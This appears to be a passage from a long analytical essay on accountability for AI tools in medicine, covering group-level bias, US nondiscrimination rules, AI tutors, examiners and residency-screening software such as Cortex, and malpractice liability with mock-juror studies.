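Individual lawsuits are poorly suited to harm that is visible only across many patients. In the table, the clinic missed 750 cases in the second group. If it had referred half of that group, as it did the first, it would have found 250 of them. A patient who sues usually has to show that the defendant's wrongdoing more likely than not caused the injury. Each of the 750 could show only a one-in-three chance that an equal referral rate would have led to a diagnosis. Unless a court compensates people for a lost chance, all of them could lose, even though 250 would have been diagnosed without the bias.

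A physician who sees a few dozen patients a week cannot detect a pattern of bias in an agent's decisions, but the hospital can, because it holds the records of everyone the agent has assessed. The developer may be able to compare many hospitals, if its contracts give it access to their data. Researchers have documented the problem for years, so both the hospital and the developer can foresee it, and the duty to look for it belongs mainly to them.

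The potassium case could be part of such a pattern. If the outside laboratory mostly serves one immigrant neighbourhood, the missing feed puts that neighbourhood's residents at greater risk than the hospital's other patients. The physician who approved the renewal could not have seen this, even with the chart open.

### The US duty to make "reasonable efforts"

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health programmes that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, whether or not a patient is injured. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that it covers both automated and non-automated tools. Since May 2025, hospitals and practices have had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs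 and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

An agent that reads whole charts will normally see a patient's age and sex, so a hospital should have little trouble identifying it as a tool that uses them. The duty applies less clearly to the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race was not one of its inputs, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. Income and homelessness are not protected characteristics, so the rule may not cover some of the differences that Omar and colleagues found. It also does not cover developers unless they receive federal health funding themselves.

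What counts as reasonable depends partly on an organisation's size and resources, and on what the developer has told it about the tool. Hospitals will have less of that information once developers no longer have to disclose source attributes. ONC's decision to leave the matter partly to the nondiscrimination rule may therefore make that rule harder to comply with.

The duty in the 2024 rule's section on decision support tools remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that treated discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list that section among the affected provisions. The government can no longer use the struck-down provisions against an agent that treats transgender patients differently.

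Enforcement against racial bias may also have become harder. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not the harm is intended. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that the change took effect immediately, without public comment.

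Bias from training data is rarely intentional, so the change removes the legal theory best suited to challenging it, disparate impact. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, warned that the Justice Department's earlier rule would make discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify and remedy. HHS's announcement does not explain how the change affects the duty under Section 1557. A hospital that makes no effort to check its tools might still breach that duty, even if it did not intend to discriminate, but HHS may have little interest in pursuing the case after giving up disparate impact elsewhere.

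According to its November 2024 report, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the American Medical Association supports the ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms but "strongly opposed" new liability for physicians who use AI. The objection is persuasive for a physician in a small practice, who cannot inspect the model, sees too few patients to find a pattern and may depend entirely on the developer's account of the tool. It is much less persuasive for a large hospital that chose the agent and holds the data. A standard that expects more of larger organisations partly meets the objection, but it places no equivalent duty on the developer, who could fix the model for everyone.

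### Where local data are scarce

A hospital can check outcomes by group only if it records them, and records are scarce in many of the places where autonomous tools could help most. Brown and Yamoah warn that models trained on unrepresentative data can worsen existing inequalities in sub-Saharan Africa. Their paper does not measure bias, and some of the evidence they cite is reassuring. In early tests in Tanzania, tuberculosis software scored 0.84 on a common measure of accuracy, meaning it would rank a person with tuberculosis above a person without it about 84% of the time. At three health facilities in Zambia between 2021 and 2023, another system matched radiologists at reading chest X-rays.

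Good results at a few sites may not hold elsewhere. For example, tuberculosis often looks different on the X-rays of people with HIV, so the software's accuracy can change with the share of patients who have HIV. A false negative leaves a person untreated and able to infect others. If nobody follows up with the people the software clears, the missed cases never enter the records, much like cases among the untested people in the feedback loop.

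Regulators can seldom demand local evidence. Brown and Yamoah report that by 2024 only seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had implemented formal AI regulation. They regard purchasing as the most immediate way to impose standards. Health ministries and hospitals could refuse to buy a system unless its developer showed how well it performed on comparable patients and gave them a way to request human review.

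Such evidence is expensive to collect. If 2% of the people who attend screening have tuberculosis, researchers would have to give about 5,000 people a reliable laboratory test to find 100 cases. If the software detected 90 of those 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Where there is no radiologist, X-rays may go unread while a programme waits for such a study. The programme could instead start screening and give laboratory tests to a random sample of the people whose X-rays the software cleared. Somebody would have to pay for those tests and be willing to suspend the software if too many came back positive.

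## Errors by AI tutors, examiners and selection tools in medical training

Medical schools and teaching hospitals also use AI to teach, assess and select trainees. A wrong grade harms the trainee straight away, while a wrong lesson may harm patients years later, when nobody can trace the injury back to the software. Few of the systems researchers have tested are full agents, but they already make the kinds of error that a more autonomous agent would act on.

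| Use | Example of an error | Who is harmed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | The "patient" describes symptoms that do not fit the disease | The trainee's future patients | Possibly years later |
| Tutors that coach a skill | The tutor rewards a poor technique or never mentions a necessary step | The trainee, if an examiner notices; otherwise future patients | Months or years later |
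| Systems that score performance | A competent trainee fails, or an incompetent one passes | The trainee who fails; the patients of the one who passes | At once for the trainee, later for patients |
| Software that screens applicants | The software misreads a grade | The applicant | Within weeks, often without the applicant knowing |

### Practising on a simulated patient

A language model can play a patient so that students can practise taking a medical history. In *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking* (2024), Holderried and colleagues examined 106 practice conversations and found more than 99% of the model's answers medically plausible. The model also gave students feedback on which topics they had covered. This feedback agreed closely with a human rater's overall (0.83, where 1 is perfect), but agreement fell below 0.6 in 8 of 45 categories,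 and a student has no way of knowing which parts are unreliable.

*Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Lavigne and colleagues of students preparing for an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates perform clinical tasks at a series of timed stations. Students with access to an AI training platform scored higher than a control group and felt better prepared. An exam score is only indirect evidence of how a student will treat patients, particularly when the software rehearses the exam itself.

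### AI tutors in simulated surgery

The most detailed evidence on AI tutors comes from McGill University in Montreal, where researchers built the Virtual Operative Assistant. It measures how a student handles the instruments in a virtual-reality brain operation and gives feedback after each attempt. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (2022), Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues randomly assigned 70 medical students to the AI tutor, a human expert teaching remotely, or no feedback. The students practised removing a tumour five times and then attempted a more realistic operation.

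On that final operation, the AI-taught students scored 0.53 points higher than those taught by the expert, on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). However, another AI system built by the same laboratory produced the scores. Human experts who did not know how each student had been taught gave the two groups average ratings of 4.63 and 4.40, a difference that chance could explain. The trial shows that the AI tutor taught students to do well on what the laboratory's software measures, but it gives much weaker evidence that they operated better.

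*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a 2026 meta-analysis of four studies with 268 participants, found low-certainty evidence that experts rated students taught by AI 0.20 points higher than students taught by human experts (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). Students taught by AI also reported more mental effort caused by how the lesson was presented. In another review, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, the largest trial involved 124 third-year students and found no significant difference between an AI tutor and a human one.

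The McGill group also looked for unintended effects of the AI tutor. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* compared 46 of the students, half of them taught by the tutor and half given no feedback, with 14 skilled surgeons. The AI-taught students damaged less healthy tissue, but they also moved their instruments more slowly and removed the tumour at a slower rate, which made their technique less like the surgeons'. The tutor's developers chose which measurements it would comment on, but the students changed other parts of their technique as well.

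Slowness may be harmless or even wise in a beginner, but how the researchers found it matters more for accountability. They found it only because they measured things the tutor did not teach, and a programme that judged its trainees by the tutor's own scores would have seen only improvement.

A later McGill trial tested an arrangement in which the AI measured students' performance and a human instructor controlled the lesson. In *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (2025), Giglio and colleagues divided 87 students into three groups. One heard the AI tutor's instructions, another heard an instructor read out the same words, and the third had an instructor who saw the AI's assessment and adapted the advice to the student. The students given personalised advice performed better than those taught by the AI alone, both in practice and on a realistic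 operation. The instructor can also notice a bad habit and answer for having taught it. But this arrangement requires an expert's time, and AI tutors are most appealing where there are few experts.

### AI examiners

*Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh and colleagues, 2023), an early study of unfair scoring, tested software that rated surgeons from videos of robotic operations at three hospitals in the United States and Europe. The software underrated good work ("underskilling") and overrated poor work ("overskilling"), and did each more often for some groups of surgeons than for others. Overskilling is more likely to go unnoticed until a patient is hurt, because a surgeon who is rated too highly has no reason to complain.

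The researchers reduced both biases by training the software to identify the moments in the video that human experts considered important. This also made the ratings more accurate, and they found similar results with medical students. The study predates today's models, and more recent work has mostly examined whether language models agree with human examiners, which does not establish that the models are fair.

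How well AI examiners agree with human ones depends on what they have to judge. In *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment* (2024), Shakur and colleagues used 2,027 recorded exams from a Texas medical school to test whether models could tell if a student had summarised the patient's history. GPT-4's agreement with human graders was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews in OSCEs* (2025), Geathers and colleagues set a harder task. They had four models rate many aspects of an interview on a graded scale. The models matched the experts' score exactly only 27% to 44% of the time, and came within one point 67% to 87% of the time. One point can decide whether a student near the pass mark has to repeat a year, though newer models may well do better.

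Human examiners are a poor standard for judging AI examiners. Murphy's *Find better ways to do medical student clerkship grading* reports that an American Medical Association council found grades for clerkships, the hospital placements in which students learn on the wards, to be inconsistent and biased. An AI examiner may therefore agree with the faculty because it has learned their faults, or disagree with them and be right. A school can check by having several examiners mark the same recordings independently, but this takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

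### The misread grades in Cortex

US medical graduates apply for residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school, through the Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS). The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) runs ERAS and from July 2025 offered the residency programmes that use it free access to Cortex, screening software from the company Thalamus. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, so Cortex extracts each applicant's clerkship grades from the transcript and shows how they compare with classmates' grades.

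Soon after the season opened on 24 September 2025, users noticed that some grades in Thalamus' Cortex did not match the official transcripts. The company acknowledged the reports on 6 October in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), which urged programmes to check grades against the original documents. Thalamus corrected the errors itself. It hid disputed grades until it could confirm them, ran the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models, and compared the results with the schools' written evaluations of their students.

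Nobody has published the number of applicants affected. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) counts 10 reported inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer enquiries, and says that in every case the faculty had identified the right grade from the official documents. But a reviewer who relied on the screen without checking those documents would have had no reason to report an error, so the count is weak evidence of how often reviewers were misled.

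Thalamus also says that Cortex, after the repairs, is more than 99.3% accurate. If that means 0.7% of displayed grades are wrong, and errors are independent, an applicant with grades in all seven of the clerkships that Cortex tracks has about a 5% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.993⁷). Errors probably cluster in transcripts from particular schools, so fewer applicants would be affected, but each would have more wrong grades. An undated product page, Thalamus' *Cortex Application Screening*, advertises accuracy above 95%. At 95% per grade, the same calculation gives about a 30% chance of at least one error.

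The company blamed poor or misaligned scans and said that the cause was text recognition, not "AI hallucination". The distinction is not so clear, because a large language model performed the text recognition on scanned transcripts, according to Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025). It would also matter little to an applicant whose honours grade became a pass.

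Thalamus stressed that programmes were supposed to use Cortex alongside the official transcript and could not filter or reject applicants by the extracted grades. But its 2024 description of the tool listed "analysis of grades without manual review of a transcript" among the key features, so Thalamus should have expected some programmes not to check the transcripts.

Applicants could not easily protect themselves because they could not see the grades that programmes saw. Thalamus did not write to each of them, saying it wanted to avoid "unnecessary panic or confusion", and later apologised to those who would have liked wider notice. It promised a portal where applicants and schools could check the extracted grades from the following season. It also said there was no evidence that the errors had changed anyone's interviews, and that only about 10% of programmes had so far used Cortex to choose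 applicants. GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*, a list by a company that reviews application essays, puts the figure for the whole first cycle at about 30%. Rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, so a lack of evidence was to be expected even if the errors did harm.

### Software with more influence over selection

Ahmed, Krane and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* that Cortex produces no ranking and makes no final decision. GradPilot describes a model that goes further, at New York University's medical school, which sorts applicants into invite, hold and reject. The school trained it on 14,555 past applications and the decisions of 99 faculty screeners. In a 2019 randomised trial with about 3,700 applications, the model and the faculty recommended interviews at similar rates, but they may not have chosen the same people. The school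 never sees how wrongly rejected applicants would have done, as with the untested patients in the feedback loop.

Using a general-purpose language model to select applicants can introduce other preferences. In *Large Language Models in Otolaryngology Residency Admissions* (Halagur, Balakrishnan and Ayoub, 2024), OpenAI models played members of a selection committee choosing among equally qualified applicants who differed in race, gender and sexual orientation. The models clearly favoured some applicants over others, and their preferences changed with the described identity of the committee member and the version of the model. A programme that switched models could therefore change whom it favours without anyone deciding to.

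An AI tool is easier to supervise when its role is smaller. *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership* describes a specialist training programme in which a language model summarised applications. The director read each complete application and checked the summary before colleagues received both. A full review took 10 to 15 minutes, and reading a summary took one or two. The colleagues save time only if they skip the full application and rely on the director's check, but they know who made that check.

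### Who answers to the trainee

A trainee with a wrong grade usually wants it corrected more than they want money. The training programme is normally the one that can correct it, and it also chose the software. A faculty member who signs the grade adopts it as their own judgement, but a teacher who must confirm 150 AI-generated marks in an afternoon has little more control than the physician in the potassium case. The vendor usually has a contract with the school or hospital but not with the trainee. *The ethical challenges in the integration of artificial intelligence* (Li, Yan and Lai, 2025), a review of 50 articles, notes that wrong AI assessments of surgical skill can make it unclear which party is liable.

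The examining body answers for AI errors in licensing and specialist exams, but it may be unable to undo the harm, as an error that did not involve AI shows. In 2025 the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, which runs exams for British physicians, discovered that it had given 283 candidates the wrong result in a September 2023 exam. It had told 222 who had passed that they had failed, and 61 who had failed that they had passed. The Federation could apologise and correct the results, but it could not give the 222 back the time they had spent on resits or the chance to apply for jobs they had missed.

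Trainees can appeal within their institution, but courts are reluctant to reconsider a grade. In the leading US case, *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a medical school did not have to give a formal hearing to a student it had dismissed for poor clinical work, because academic evaluation is a matter of expert judgement. In *Regents v. Ewing* (1985), it said judges should overrule an academic decision only if it departs so far from academic norms that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". In England and Wales, the independent body that reviews students' complaints can examine a university's procedures but not overrule its academic judgement.

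Courts defer to a school's academic decisions on the assumption that an academic made a judgement. In *Horowitz*, seven practising physicians had separately assessed the student before the dismissal became final. If software fails a student and a teacher approves the result without reading it, the school has a much weaker claim to deference, since arguably nobody exercised professional judgement. No leading decision has settled this. A school that wants to keep that deference therefore has a practical reason to record who reviewed a mark and what they looked at.

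A misread transcript is a clerical error, so deference to academic judgment should not protect it, but the error is hard to find. The US student privacy law, FERPA, lets students inspect their school records and ask for corrections, but it generally does not protect applicants. European data protection law is more helpful. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, which gives candidates a right to see them. The same reasoning should apply to comments written by an AI examiner. European law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person.

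The EU AI Act will add duties for the companies and schools involved. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they decide who is admitted to education, evaluate what students have learned, or watch for cheating during exams. It also lists recruitment software, which is relevant to residency selection because residents are usually employees. From December 2027, these systems will need human oversight as well as the logs described earlier. A person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role. The Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The maker of a transcript reader might try to rely on them, but software that profiles applicants cannot qualify. A simulated patient that gives no marks may fall outside the high-risk category, even though its errors could eventually affect real patients.

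### Is an agent like a supervised resident?

Hospitals already let doctors in training do work that someone more senior answers for. If a resident had prepared the renewals in the potassium case, the supervising physician would be expected to know how experienced the resident was, limit what the resident did alone, and check risky prescriptions more closely than routine ones. The supervisor would be to blame for trusting the resident without good reason, but not for every mistake the resident made.

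A hospital should widen an agent's autonomy task by task as evidence accumulates, much as supervisors do with residents, and whoever widens it should be able to justify the decision. Ahmady, Kohan and Monajemi (2026), in *AI Agents and the Future of Clinical Judgment in Medical Education*, insist that responsibility must stay with human practitioners and educators. Supervising agents in this way would be part of what they must do to deserve that responsibility.

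However, the comparison between an AI agent and a resident fails in several respects. Residents share responsibility with their supervisor because they owe the patient a duty of care, can lose their licence, and can refuse an order they think dangerous. An agent cannot be answerable in any of these ways, so a resident's share of responsibility has to go to other people. If it all goes to the supervisor, the supervisor answers for more than they would with a resident, while often controlling less.

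A supervisor can also draw conclusions from a resident's good work that they cannot draw from an agent's. A resident who manages complicated drug regimens well will almost certainly notice that a blood test is 14 months old, and can telephone the laboratory. An agent may handle the regimen perfectly but still miss the date every time. A resident's good work one month is evidence of how they will work the next, but an agent's is less reliable evidence because the developer may replace its model overnight. A fault in an agent can also affect every hospital that uses it, rather than only the patients one careless resident sees.

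A resident who learns why a renewal was dangerous will probably remember it, but an agent may repeat the mistake the next day unless somebody changes its instructions, software or model, which the supervising physician usually has no power to do. Supervising residents also trains future supervisors, which supervising an agent does not do. If the agent takes over the work on which residents used to practise, there may be fewer people able to supervise it.

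### Skills that trainees never acquire

Experienced doctors can lose a skill they stop using, as the fall in unaided detection among Polish endoscopists may show. Trainees who have always worked with AI may never acquire the skill, which is harder to detect because they have no earlier performance for comparison. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* reports research suggesting that overuse of AI can harm critical thinking and clinical skills. Ahmady and colleagues worry that students who hand the central reasoning to an agent will get too little practice at it.

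Some of the clearest evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues followed nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students in mathematics lessons. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Mathematics exercises differ greatly from clinical reasoning, but the trial shows that good results during assisted practice can conceal poor learning, and that the tool's design makes a large difference.

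A patient injured because a doctor never learned something can sue the doctor, but is unlikely to win a claim against the doctor's teachers. In *Moore v. Vanderloo* (1986), a patient who suffered a stroke after a chiropractor manipulated her neck sued the college that trained him. The Iowa Supreme Court refused to recognise a claim for educational malpractice, partly because it saw no workable standard for judging the teaching and thought it too uncertain whether the teaching had caused the injury. In *Swidryk v. Saint Michael's Medical Center* (1985), a New Jersey court rejected a similar claim by a resident who faced a malpractice suit and blamed the hospital's director of medical education for inadequate training.

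An AI tutor makes causation even harder to prove, because a doctor may have used several versions of several products, none of which recorded what they taught. A complete record would help only if a tutor had taught something wrong. If the doctor never learned a skill during residency because an agent did the work, there would be no lesson to record.

Each party can reasonably say that someone else is responsible for the loss. The developer sold a tool for getting work done, the hospital used it to clear a backlog, and the training programme certified a resident whose results looked excellent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in active responsibility, in which nobody regards preventing the harm as their job.

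The training programme is best placed to do this, since it already certifies that its graduates are competent. It could periodically test residents, without AI, on the tasks where they would have to notice an agent's mistake. Ahmady and colleagues also recommend simulations that expose trainees to diagnostic uncertainty and the limits of AI advice. For prescription renewals, the test could be as simple as a chart with normal results, two drugs that raise potassium, and a blood test from the year before.

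## When clinicians and hospitals are negligent

The four elements of negligence are duty, breach, causation and harm, and courts have had few chances to apply them to AI. Richard Anderson, who runs The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). It may be too early for them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology arrived, the first over CT after eight years, and the first over MRI after four. Until AI cases reach judgment, lawyers have to reason from older cases.

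### The four elements in the potassium case

Duty is the easiest element of negligence to prove. A physician who signs a prescription owes the patient reasonable care, even if the two have never met. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* explains that hospitals have a well-established duty to provide safe equipment and train staff to use it.

The physician probably breached the duty, because a competent physician would not renew these two drugs based on a 14-month-old potassium result. The best defence is that approving renewals in batches is normal practice. An expert witness might testify to this, since Utah's policy memorandum describes covering clinicians who work through queues of renewals with limited review. That testimony would help most in states where professional custom sets the standard of care. In other states, the standard is what a reasonable physician would have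 done, and a jury could find the custom itself careless.

Blaming the agent would probably not help a clinician's defense. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* describes several lines of cases in which physicians bore the consequences of other people's mistakes. Courts have allowed claims against practitioners who relied on an intake form that did not ask for a complete history. An approval screen that leaves out the date of a blood test is much like that form. Courts have also generally been reluctant to let physicians reduce their liability because a drug company gave inadequate warnings.

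The hospital would find the pace of work hardest to defend. It could defend the missing laboratory feed by showing that many hospitals have similar gaps, but it chose the pace of nine seconds per renewal itself. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a clinic that turns its physicians into "controllers" of an AI system's output, then gives them more patients because checking is quick. They warn that the physicians may take the blame for a workflow the clinic designed.

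Causation is harder to prove against the physician than against the hospital. Noticing the old date would have protected the patient only if the physician had then ordered a test, received the result in time and stopped the drugs. The patient has to show that careful review would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If each of those three steps was 75% likely once the one before it had happened, the chance of all three was 42% (0.75³), below the 50% threshold. A jury may not multiply the probabilities this way, and the outside laboratory's result would help the patient by showing that the potassium was already high. The claim against the hospital needs fewer steps because, with a working feed, the agent would only have had to refuse the renewal. Repeated runs could test whether it would have done so.

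The patient was clearly harmed, since they went to hospital with a dangerous condition. But a retired patient who recovers after a short stay has lost no wages, and might struggle to find a lawyer because American malpractice lawyers usually earn a share of what they win. If a pharmacist had stopped the prescription, the patient would have had no claim, however careless the physician and the hospital had been.

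### Eight combinations of advice and response

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the best-known analysis of how the standard of care applies to AI advice. It considers eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard or unusual care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it.

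| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Physician's response | Outcome | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Injury | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | No |
| Unusual care | No | Follows | Injury | Yes |
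| Unusual care | No | Rejects | Good | No |

The physician is liable in only two of the eight scenarios, those in which the physician departed from standard care and the patient was injured, regardless of what the AI recommended. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool", a phrase quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. This disadvantages patients, because AI could be most valuable when it recommends something better than standard care, which is when physicians have a legal reason to ignore it.

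Two of the answers could change as AI becomes part of normal practice. A physician who follows unusual AI advice that turns out to be wrong could argue that competent colleagues would have followed it too, and one who rejects unusual advice that turns out to be right could become liable for keeping to the old treatment. In a passage quoted by HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected the defence to arrive "well before" the liability. Their prediction makes sense because many American courts protect physicians who follow a respectable minority of the profession, and those who keep to an older practice can remain such a minority for years.

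AI will probably become part of the standard of care one speciality at a time, as regulators clear products and medical societies include them in guidelines. This had not happened in surgery by 2025. Medical Economics (2025) reports on focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not see AI as part of the current standard of care, although many expected that to change.

The potassium case belongs in the seventh row because renewing these drugs without a recent test is unusual care, the advice was wrong and the physician followed it. But the analysis works best when the physician can tell that the advice is unusual. Renewing two common drugs looked standard, and it was unusual only because nobody had ordered a blood test. The analysis also applies only when a physician decides whether to follow the advice. When an agent sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, no physician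 makes that decision, and the patient has to argue that the hospital was negligent in using the agent that way.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

In American malpractice trials, juries usually decide whether a physician met the standard of care, and they may not reason as legal scholars do. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

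*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also found nothing. This difference is more informative than the percentages, because many people would side against a radiologist who missed a fatal cancer whatever the software had found.

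Participants were also less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This leniency was reasonable. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 9 of those 10 along with 5% of the healthy scans. About 50 of its 59 alarms will be false. A radiologist who overruled every alarm would be right about 85% of the time, but the only patients who sue are those for whom the alarm was correct. Unless jurors are told the error rate, they hear only about the correct alarm that the radiologist overruled. A hospital that wants to defend its radiologists therefore needs to record the AI's false alarms.

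The order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 participants read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so participants were giving credit for care taken, which is what they are supposed to judge under negligence law. A physician could do the same for renewals by reviewing each chart before seeing the agent's recommendation, but would lose most of the time the agent saves.

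An earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), tested the four combinations in the grid that end in injury. In March 2020, American adults judged a physician whose patient had ovarian cancer. The standard dose of a chemotherapy drug was 900 mg every three weeks, and the unusual dose was 4,500 mg. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. The table gives average ratings of how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7, with higher numbers better for the physician.

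| AI's advice and the physician's response | Liable according to Price and colleagues? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, followed | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual, followed | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Participants agreed with the legal analysis about the last row, where the physician rejected standard advice and gave something else, but disagreed with it about unusual advice. In 2020 they thought it slightly more reasonable to follow such advice when it was wrong than to reject it when it was right. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the two as equivalent in their own results, but their test counts a gap of up to about 0.8 points as equivalent, so a small preference could still exist. The German physicians' views matter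 because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge. These physicians were more lenient than the American public and seemed to give more weight to the AI's advice.

Both groups of researchers conclude that liability need not discourage physicians from following AI. Together with Bernstein's results, their findings suggest that it may discourage physicians from disagreeing with AI, which is a problem if the AI is wrong. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which radiologists order unnecessary scans because overruling an alarm feels too risky. Those scans cost money and cause anxiety but seldom lead to a lawsuit.

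Bettelheim cites a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* in which Johns Hopkins University researchers noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They attributed this to a perception that the human operator controls the technology. This is some evidence for Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, although it concerns what people think and not whom courts have blamed. Physicians are worried enough that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield them.

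### What simulated cases leave out

Researchers use invented cases because real ones are scarce and slow, and most end in private settlements. An experiment can also change a single fact, such as whether the AI flagged the scan, and measure its effect, which is impossible with real trials. The results may matter even for cases that settle, because lawyers negotiate based on what they think a jury would do.

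But a physician's chance of losing a lawsuit can't be estimated from an experiment of this kind. Participants in Tobia and colleagues' study heard no opposing experts, and those in the later version were told that causation was not in dispute, though it might be the main dispute in the potassium case. The researchers also excluded people who failed comprehension or attention checks or did not finish. In 2020 they removed about a third of those who completed the study, and in 2023 almost half of the Americans who took part. Courts have no such test for jurors who misunderstand the evidence. The wording of the question also matters. Most of Bernstein's participants sided against the radiologist when AI had flagged the scan, but average ratings in the chemotherapy studies mostly favoured the physician, perhaps because participants only had to say whether a reasonable physician *could* have made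 the same decision.

Real trials may sometimes be worse for the physician. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the specialist who missed it. A defence lawyer can normally reply that everything looks obvious in hindsight, but that reply is much weaker if software marked the abnormality before the patient was harmed.

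None of these experiments involved an agent that prepares orders. Jurors might be more forgiving of a physician who failed to notice a missing blood test than of one who dismissed an explicit warning, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Whether ignoring AI could become negligent

Physicians might one day be negligent if they don't consult AI. The strongest evidence for such a duty comes from a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI "doctors" question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

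A patient whose physician missed a diagnosis could use these figures to argue that a careful physician would have asked the software. Courts have occasionally found a whole profession careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test people that young. The same reasoning could apply to consulting an AI system if doing so becomes nearly as cheap and harmless as the glaucoma test.

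For now, the case against such a duty is stronger. Few courts have followed *Helling*, and most still look to what competent physicians actually do. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the Microsoft study was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes. Park (2026), in a Korean news report, adds that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, but the physicians in the comparison were internists and generalists. A physician who refers a baffling case to a specialist has done what the profession expects. A correct diagnosis is also only part of good care, since the replayed cases described earlier often included a dangerous decision before the right answer.

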